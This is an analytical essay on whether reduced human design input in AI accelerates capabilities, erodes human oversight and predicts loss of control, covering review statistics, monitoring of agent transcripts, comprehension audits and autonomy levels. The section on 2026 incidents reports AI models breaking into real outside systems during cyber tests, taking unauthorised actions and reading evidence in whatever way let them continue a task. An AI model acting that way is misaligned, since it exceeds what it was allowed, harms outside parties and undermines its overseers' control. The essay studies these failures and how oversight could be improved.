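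A much smaller increase in skill can produce a tenfold increase in successful exploits, because an exploit usually takes several steps that all have to work. If it takes ten steps, each with the same chance of success, Opus 4.6's success rate of 1.7% would correspond to about a 66% chance per step, and Mythos's 17.5% to about 84%. A steady improvement in general coding skill could therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. Tracking success on the individual steps would give much more warning than tracking only completed attacks.

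The British government's AI Security Institute had tracked AI hacking skills since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. If the trend had continued, a model as good as Mythos at writing exploits would have appeared around November 2026. Assuming Anthropic's account is right, nobody planned the ability, but anyone extrapolating from the tests would have expected it and been wrong about the date by some months. This supports a weaker version of premise 2, in which less task-specific design makes it harder to predict when abilities will appear. An ability in a field that nobody was testing would have been a much greater surprise.

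### Whether computation sets the pace

The main objection to premise 2 is that computation both replaced human design, as Sutton described, and produced the gains in ability. Falling design input would then be a by-product of growing computing power and would not itself explain the gains. Mythos also fits this reading. The newsletter *Claude Mythos #3* argued that the model was in line with earlier trends, given its larger size and the time that had passed, and that the real change was that developers could make models bigger again.

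Even the classic games results are open to this objection. After AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a commenter under Yudkowsky's post estimated that AlphaZero had used about 5,000 times as much raw processing power as Stockfish during the match. If each doubling of speed adds 20 rating points to a conventional chess program, equally powerful hardware would have given Stockfish roughly 240 more points, enough to explain AlphaZero's winning margin. The estimate is crude, since Stockfish could not have run efficiently on Google's chips. Still, the match alone doesn't show that a program with less human chess knowledge is better when computing power is equal.

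A fair test of premise 2 would vary the amount of human design while keeping computation fixed. DeepMind's experiments of roughly this kind had mixed results. AlphaGo Zero ended up stronger without human games, while MuZero ended up weaker on Ms. Pac-Man without its tree search and usual training method. Removing design seems to help when the removed part was holding the system to a human standard, and to hurt when it was contributing to performance. "Less design" is therefore too broad a description to predict the speed of progress.

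For AI research as a whole, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modelled output as

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of people in relevant occupations and *A* is productivity. They set α at 0.20 because American research organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on staff. With that figure, doubling computing power raises output by 15%, and doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%. Computing power still contributed a great deal because it grew so fast. It doubled about every two years, or five times in a decade, and five increases of 15% double output. That matches the ten years that AI papers and patents took to double.

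The fit is less close for AI performance, which doubled every two and a half to three years on the index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of benchmarks. They suggest that their figures understate *K* because AI's share of all computing has grown. The value of α is also uncertain because it comes from spending patterns across research in general. By the same method, a company that spent 80% of its budget on computing would have an α of 0.80, and the effects of computers and people would swap.

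AI researchers gave the opposite ranking in a survey from autumn 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked them to imagine that only half as much of each of five inputs had been available over the previous decade. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing prices would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. But the differences were modest, which Grace and colleagues read as evidence against the idea that cheap computing dominates. An unexpectedly large number of people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

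Comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compare the growth of computation with the improvements that human researchers made to algorithms. Between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, while the computation used in leading training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Another commenter cites estimates for image recognition in which computation grew about fourfold a year and the amount needed for a given result fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 10. Given that range, algorithms could have mattered much less than computation or considerably more.

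None of these estimates isolates task-specific design, because nearly all the research they count is general. They suggest that computation alone did not determine the speed of progress, and that people's general work on algorithms remained important while task-specific work was falling. That history does not fit a simple account in which progress speeds up because people do less.

The story becomes more plausible if AI systems take over the general work as well. In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, *L* stands for people, whose number grows slowly. If AI researchers replaced them and grew in number in proportion to computing power, doubling computing power would double both *K* and *L*, which would double output instead of raising it by 15%. Progress would speed up because there was far more research labour, even though less of it was human.

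The formula assumes that researchers can make up for scarce computers, but Ngo gave a reason to doubt that they can do so indefinitely. He expected an advanced AI to improve itself mainly by changing its training method and then undergoing much more training. It would still have to wait for the computers to finish that training, however quickly it thought of a better method.

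## Does less design weaken human oversight?

If abilities can appear unplanned, people need to be able to notice them and step in. According to Premise 3, this gets harder as human design input falls.

Design work could support oversight in three ways. Designers know what they built, such as the features a pedestrian detector uses. A team that builds a system in steps can also check the result of each step and stop to make corrections. Finally, hands-on work keeps people in practice, so an engineer who writes training code every day is more likely to spot a mistake in somebody else's.

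### A contained learner and an unsupervised program

AlphaZero is a hard case for premise 3 because it had almost none of this support. Its designers did not choose its weights and could not say what most of the weights did. Nobody corrected its play during training. It also made decades of practice at writing rules for playing chess well unnecessary. Yet people had complete control over it. It could only choose legal moves, its designers could switch off the computers it ran on, and the worst result of a mistake was a lost game.

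Suppose that in 2005 an employee wrote a program that pays a company's suppliers. She chose every rule herself, including one that approves any invoice under $5,000 from a known supplier. She could correct the program while she was writing it, but nobody has tried since. She has left the company and taken her knowledge of the program with her, and her successors have never processed an invoice by hand. The program still runs every night, and nobody looks at what it pays. A dishonest supplier who learned about the limit could collect $4,900 a week for years.

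Human design is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control. It does more to help people understand a system, provided they read the code. A new employee could read the payment program and find the $5,000 rule in an afternoon, but nobody can read a network's weights that way.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues distinguish how much oversight AI research needs from how much it gets:

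oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Demand for oversight rises with the number of errors, the amount of work to check and the harm a bad decision could do. The oversight people achieve depends partly on their capacity (their expertise, time and tools), but a company can also leave capacity unused to save money. Chan and colleagues give no units, so the formula is mainly useful for working out which effects widen the gap and which narrow it. It also explains the two cases above. AlphaZero needed very little oversight, so its gap was small. The payment program gets no checking, though it needs perhaps a few hours a month.

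Automation can narrow the gap in several ways. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check results. Agents leave far more to inspect than human colleagues do, because they log their actions, often with written reasoning. AI tools can search those logs on a scale that people cannot. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept. If agents make fewer mistakes than people, reviewers also have fewer to catch.

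Chan and colleagues compare this to programming languages. Programmers once wrote a processor's basic instructions themselves. Most now write in a more convenient language, which a program called a compiler translates into those instructions. Hardly anyone reads the translation, but developers can build more complex software than before, and it still behaves roughly as they intended. Giving up that hands-on work left people with more control. The comparison would apply to AI agents if they followed instructions as reliably as compilers do, but several incidents in 2026 showed that they do not yet.

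Automation can also widen the gap. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to find errors. Some results may be hard for anyone to follow, for instance if they use new mathematics. Faster progress leaves less time for each decision and may raise the stakes, since the next model could be a bigger jump than the last. If only a handful of people still take part, fewer colleagues could object to a dangerous decision.

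The time researchers save on coding will not necessarily make up for this. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week writing code and 10 hours reviewing ten changes, an hour each. Agents then take over the coding and produce 60 changes a week. She doubles her reviewing to 20 hours, so each change gets 20 minutes. She does more oversight, but the gap has still grown unless AI tools let her review three times as fast. Chan and colleagues also point out that researchers may spend the saved time making models more capable.

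### Skills that fade without practice

The argument about practice comes from industrial automation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, discussed factories and aircraft in which a computer handled normal operation and a person was supposed to take over when something went wrong. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may have lost them. When he takes over, he may make the process swing back and forth around its target, and he will find it hard to tell whether the plant or his own handling is at fault. He also has to know what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, which is not possible in an emergency.

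Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not reliably solve this, because they can copy figures without taking them in. A more basic problem is that companies often install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, which leaves the person with little basis for rejecting its decisions.

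The damage may take years to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations of operators would lack that experience. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about programmers. A junior developer who learned badly in 2025 would normally take on senior work between 2030 and 2035, so companies might not notice a shortage of capable reviewers until then.

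Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or else giving them a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she also wanted training to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge's argument supports premise 3 less than it appears to. Engineers had designed those control systems in detail, and she warned that the designers' errors could be a major source of trouble. The operators lost their skills because they no longer ran the plant, even though people still designed as much of it as before.

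Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents. Users have to approve one request after another, so they stop reading closely and gradually lose the skills needed to judge the work. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, models may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. The loop is a hypothesis that this position paper does not test, and much of the paper's evidence about skills comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation.

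Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. That answer is good for an agent that is sending money or deleting files, but weaker for one that writes code, since the code can wait until someone has time to read it. As remedies, they recommend regular work without AI, rotating reviewers between tasks, and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. They concede that tracking reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance.

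### An experiment on learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested part of this argument in a randomized experiment. They recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and the ideas behind the library.

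The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010), which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a large part of a reviewer's job. One likely reason is that the developers without AI had more practice finding errors during the tasks. They ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them themselves. The AI group was not significantly faster overall, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

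Scores varied even more within the AI group, depending on how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
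| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last row is the most interesting for premise 3. These developers left the writing to the AI, as those in the first row did, but then tried to understand the result. If the pattern is real, people can understand code they did not write. But the pattern rests on two people, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

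The experiment has other limits. It lasted about an hour and used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect because agents require even less human participation. The researchers also paid participants a flat fee and told them to work fast, so participants had little reason to learn the library well. Finally, the experiment measured how well people learned something new, whereas Bainbridge was mainly concerned with experts losing skills they already have.

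Some developers report the opposite experience. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described taking on work they could not do before. Some also described learning new skills with AI. Both findings could be true, because AI can help someone do unfamiliar work without teaching them enough to check it. The survey relied on developers' own accounts and did not test their understanding.

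### Review comments in open-source projects

People can also lose oversight by reviewing less, regardless of who designed the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares code review in the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with code review from October 2025 to June 2026. It covers 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI.

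Among changes with no visible sign of AI use, the share that got a human review held steady at around 80%, but the number of human comments per thousand lines fell from about 4.0 to 1.8, or 46% of its earlier level. Changes with visible AI use got 1.4 human comments per thousand lines in June 2026, or 36% of the earlier 4.0.

Most of this decline came from longer changes. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without visible AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. Changes with visible AI use averaged about 770 lines and also received about 1.1 comments. The amount of code grew much faster than the number of comments. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%.

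Human review was least common for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed roughly half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only about a fifth in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the share fell much less, to around 40%. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume and did not establish how much of their work came from AI.

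Comments are only a rough measure of attention. A reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add, and automatic reviewers may now catch small problems before a person looks. The line counts also include software-generated files, which people don't normally review line by line. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in only 17% of the most recent changes, but some popular tools leave none. The changes without visible AI use therefore probably include much AI-written code, which may explain why comments fell for both groups.

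The study also does not show whether more errors got through. A company could check this using one of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose, by recording how often AI-generated code and analyses turn out to have defects and comparing work that received different amounts of oversight.

### How much people read inside AI companies

AI companies leave most monitoring of their internal agents to other AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, estimate from company reports that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of what agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems then filter and summarise them, and people read about 50.

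A small percentage is not alarming by itself. Most transcripts record routine work, and the percentage falls whenever agents do more, even if people read as much as before. It also leaves out engineers who check the results of tasks they gave to agents. It matters more whether the monitors pick out the right 50 transcripts and whether people recognise a problem when they see one.

Apollo Research has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of real agent activity. Neither company has published a similar test of its human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose such a test and cite airport security as a precedent. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts fictitious weapons into the X-ray images that its screeners see and measures how often they notice them. Such tests may make reviewers look better than they are, since people behave differently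 when they suspect a test.

Human reviewers could also fall behind in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people read 50 transcripts a week, the review would take about two years. A company would presumably assign more staff, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt this would be enough in a severe incident. Better monitors would reduce the load, though a monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks, especially if both run on similar models.

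### Comprehension audits

People can approve a change without understanding it, so Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people responsible as well as the code. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research, such as a new training method or an experiment, and study it without telling the team. They then question the team at short notice for up to about 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers.

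Each important part of the design, the code and the research process needs at least one member who can show a thorough understanding of it. The standard is slightly lower for experimental results. Nobody has to explain why a model's weights produce its behaviour, because the field can't do that. An audit can therefore check people's understanding of how they made a model, but not of what it learned.

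Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented case. A team has a program, mostly written by agents, that scores experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks about experiments that stop early, he says the program leaves them out of the ranking, but it actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed ones, so an unfinished experiment could win. The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every change to the code.

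After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team could show that it understood it. Repeated failures would cost the unit its authority to release anything. Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a share *f* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss a single dangerous project.

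A pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, or about 52 hours per audit, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors to the company and give them access. Even at $500 an hour, the pilot would cost less than $600,000, which is very little for a leading AI company. Delayed releases could cost far more, and few outsiders have the necessary expertise.

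Nobody has run such an audit at a leading AI company. If the pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. The ban on AI answers could also be hard to enforce. In an early trial for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Using AI would be harder in a live interview, but a team could still have AI coach it beforehand.

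### Less design or less review?

The effect on oversight depends on why design input fell. When learning from data replaced hand-made features, people lost knowledge of what the system contained. In image recognition, much of that loss came with AlexNet in 2012, long before AI agents wrote most of the code at leading companies. Later game-playing systems needed even less task-specific design, but researchers still wrote the learning methods, ran the experiments and inspected the results, so they stayed in practice and could still correct mistakes.

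Using the same general design work for more tasks need not weaken human oversight much. A team can study one shared training method more closely than it could study each of a hundred separate methods. However, a mistake in the shared method would affect every task.

The risk is greater when AI systems do the designing, because people have fewer natural occasions to stop and check the design, and less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the concern about practice, at least for people who are learning something new. AI also makes design so easy that there is far more to check, and the open-source figures suggest that human review has not kept up.

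Premise 3 is therefore too general. Most of the recent evidence points to too little review and practice for the amount of work that AI produces, and companies can address this without going back to designing everything by hand. They could limit agents' output to what people can check, spend more of the saved time on review, or require staff to show that they understand the results. None of these measures would reveal what a model's weights contain, so the loss of that kind of knowledge does follow from less design.

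## Is it a leading indicator of AI acting beyond human control?

A system that people understand poorly does little harm if it can only choose chess moves. Premise 4 is that falling design input is an early sign of systems that act beyond human control. This inference seems easier to justify than it is, because people use the word "autonomy" for at least three different things.

### Learning, acting and permission

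Learning autonomy concerns how a system gains its skills, and acting autonomy concerns how long it can pursue a task without direction. Permission is what a system is allowed and technically able to do without human approval. A company can change a system's permission in a minute by changing a setting, but both kinds of autonomy depend on the model and the software around it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy in this sense is close to permission. The paper describes five levels and illustrates each with an agent that has the same model, tools and request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

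| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on request, for instance by summarising a report |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and the user gives feedback but may have no way to take over |
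| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks only when it is stuck or needs a password or a signature |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy in this sense if it has to ask permission before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator could have a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. Feng and colleagues say the second agent lacks agency, the capacity to act intentionally, because agency depends partly on an agent's tools.

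*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from independence in carrying it out. Under its scheme, an agent could be allowed to make a payment but need a person to confirm it first. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a view that seems to conflict with this, in which systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their abilities grow. The two views are compatible if ability limits how much independence an agent can use well, and people then decide how much of it to grant.

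### How people extend permission

Evidence from real use suggests that people often grant AI less autonomy than they could. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in its coding tool, Claude Code. The median turn, timed from when Claude started working to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

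That growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users also seem to have grown more trusting of the tool. New users let Claude run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had switched from approving each step to watching for problems. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined.

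Human expertise can also increase how much an agent does alone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A typical instruction from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, while one from an expert led to about twelve. Instructing an agent is part of operating it, so this work doesn't count as design input, but the findings mean that agents often act most independently when the people directing them are most skilled at it.

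Both studies used Claude to classify what happened, and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Still, the studies show that permission changed within months for reasons that have little to do with how much design a task needs.

### Where the argument changes meaning

The slide from one kind of autonomy to another is easiest to see when the argument is written out:

1. The system acquired its skills with little human design.
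2. So it is autonomous.
3. Autonomous systems act without human direction.
4. So this system will act without human direction, and people may lose control of it.

Line 2 follows from line 1 only if "autonomous" refers to learning, and line 3 is true only if it refers to acting. Line 4 also requires a premise about what the system is permitted to do, since a system that acts alone is still under control if people have limited what it can reach and can stop it.

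Real systems fill every combination of design input and acting autonomy:

| | Low acting autonomy | High acting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **High design input** | A hand-coded classifier, such as an early pedestrian detector | A heavily scaffolded agent, such as the best software-repair systems of 2024 |
| **Low design input** | MuZero | A general agent of 2026, such as Claude Code |

MuZero's low rating here is debatable. It plays whole games without help, so Feng and colleagues might call it highly autonomous but lacking in agency. It is rated low because it can only make legal moves or press a joystick.

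Design input and acting autonomy could still be correlated, even though there are examples of all four combinations of high and low. But premise 4 requires design input to fall before acting autonomy rises, and neither case seems to have followed that order. In games, design input fell and acting autonomy did not change. In software repair, systems gained acting autonomy while people were still building elaborate scaffolds, and the need for those scaffolds seems to have declined afterwards.

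The argument can be made to work for general models. Working through a long task is a skill, and a model that transfers skills between tasks can apply it to jobs nobody prepared it for. In 2024, someone who wanted an agent for a new kind of job might have had to build one. Now a paragraph of instructions is often enough. For such models, falling design input makes acting autonomy easier to obtain and more widespread. This link depends on transfer between tasks, so it doesn't apply to a system like DreamerV3, which needs little design but learns one task at a time.

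### What drove the incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve hidden information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. It was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left the connection open. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models had plenty of acting autonomy.

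The faulty setup was the immediate cause of the four incidents, and Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In July it described the first three as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, but it has since withdrawn that description. A faulty setup also cannot explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

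Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning the models from partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 had kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It went ahead far less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to read evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

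Ability was necessary too, since a weaker model could not have broken in. But it does not explain which models behaved worst. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs and the more capable Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the test software is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models also recognised that the test was a simulation, which makes their behaviour harder to judge.

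The three causes combine roughly like this:

chance of an incident = chance of an opening × chance that the model can use it × chance that it is willing to

If the opening and the ability stay the same, lowering the last factor from 82% to 33% cuts the risk by 60%. Isolating the test environment cuts the risk almost to zero, whatever the model is willing to do. Human design input per task is not part of this product, though it could affect the second factor, ability, by making a capable model easier to apply.

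A different kind of human work did affect the third factor. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised in some early environments that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those environments a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

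People worried about falling human input could fairly cite this as a case where less human work led to worse behaviour, but the missing work was general design aimed at conduct. Both versions could attempt a hacking exercise from a written instruction, so the human hours spent on that specific task would have been about the same for the safer version and the riskier one.

### What a leading indicator has to do

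To be useful as a warning, a quantity has to meet six conditions:

- **It moves first**, early enough for people to respond.
- **It is causally linked** to the danger, if only through a shared cause.
- **It misses little**, so that danger rarely arrives without a signal.
- **It raises few false alarms**, because people stop responding to a signal that is usually wrong.
- **It resists gaming** by those who would benefit from a different reading.
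- **It has a threshold** at which a particular person or organisation would do something.

The third and fourth conditions can be combined in one number, the likelihood ratio:

r = chance of the signal when danger follows / chance of the signal when it does not

The odds of danger after a signal are the odds before it multiplied by r, where r is how many times as common the signal is before danger as at other times. If the odds start at 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) and r is 4, they become 4 to 9 (about 31%). If the signal appears every year whether or not danger follows, r is 1 and the chance stays at 10%. A quantity that has been falling for more than a decade is close to this second case.

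### The indicator in 2017, 2020, 2023 and 2026

Nobody tracked task-specific hours at these dates, so the readings below come from the systems described in earlier sections. An alarm counts as correct if AI systems began acting outside their intended limits within three years.

| Year | Design input | Signal | What followed within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fell sharply for Go, with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Alarm | MuZero, which still only played games |
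| 2020 | Fell from thousands of labels to a few examples for many text tasks, with GPT-3 | Alarm | Chatbots that answered questions |
| 2023 | Already low for short text tasks, still high for long tasks with tools | Mixed | The 2026 incidents |
| 2026 | Low for many long tasks as well | Alarm | Unknown, but the incidents had already begun |

On this scoring, the indicator raised two false alarms, gave an unclear reading when a warning would have been most useful, and became clear only during the incidents. GPT-3 could do tasks that take a person about nine seconds, and GPT-4, in 2023, could do tasks that take about four minutes. Neither could have spent ten hours trying to break into a computer.

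This result depends on the three-year window, which a defender could call arbitrary. With a six-year window, the 2020 alarm is correct, and with a nine-year window, so is the 2017 alarm. This is a reasonable argument that the trend showed where AI was heading in the long run. Someone who took GPT-3 as evidence that broad, cheap competence was coming would have been right, when many experts were wrong. But every alarm is correct if the window is long enough, and people can't use a warning that could mean three years or nine to decide when to act.

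All four incidents involved general-purpose models, which need little design for each task, so the indicator may miss few such cases. But nearly every harmless use of AI in 2026 also involves these models. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found only the four incidents. Low design input may be close to necessary for an AI that could act beyond human control in many fields at once, yet be almost useless for predicting which systems will do so.

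There are also very few cases to test the indicator against. The four dates in the table are not independent, because a handful of laboratories produced all these systems using related methods and ever more computation. The four incidents were all caused by one company's models, in tests that one outside partner built with similar faults in the setup. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. The event that worries people most, an AI permanently escaping control, has not happened, so nobody can calculate how often any indicator would miss it.

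Design input would also become less informative as it approaches zero, when people most need the information. Once most tasks need only a written instruction, the hours spent on design cannot fall much further, however much more capable the models become. Nobody has proposed a number of hours at which a company or government should act.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known rival indicator is METR's time horizon. METR times people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can act alone. Models usually finish the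 tasks several times faster than people.

This measures acting autonomy much more directly than design input does. It also distinguishes the four dates better, because it was seconds in 2020, minutes in 2023 and hours in 2026. Its level is meaningful by itself, so people could set a threshold, such as a working week.

The main problem with the time-horizon measure in 2026 is that it has too few long tasks to test the newest models well. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, used the trend to guess that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Having so few long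 tasks also makes the results more sensitive to small choices in the analysis, and METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful. This matters for premise 4 because a system that must decide for itself what is worth doing needs judgement as well as skill at tasks with a clear answer.

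The time horizon also doesn't measure how a model is inclined to act or what it is permitted to do. The reckless Mythos 5 and a better-behaved model of equal skill would have had the same time horizon.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

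L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published these figures in November 2026 for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Unlike design input, this measure showed a distinct change in a particular month.

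The meaning of this signal is disputed. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs bigger, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the models did improve suddenly, but the seven-fold acceleration is a one-time catch-up, not a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Data from other companies, or another year of data from OpenAI, would help settle this.

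Loss also misses much of what makes a model an effective agent. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Conversely, loss broke from its trend in 2026 while two broader indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this happened because models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as written reasoning, to improve their answers.

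### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Feng and colleagues cite Anthropic's October 2024 policy and Google DeepMind's framework, which used the ability to complete particular multi-step tasks alone, such as AI research or earning money, as thresholds for risk. These thresholds are the only indicators discussed here that both concern autonomous action directly and come with a response the companies have promised to make.

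Feng and colleagues object that a pass-or-fail test can misrepresent the danger. Suppose one agent earns money by itself, while another fails the test because it needs a person to click "approve" once. The framework would rate the first as more dangerous, although the risks are about the same in practice because anyone could click the button.

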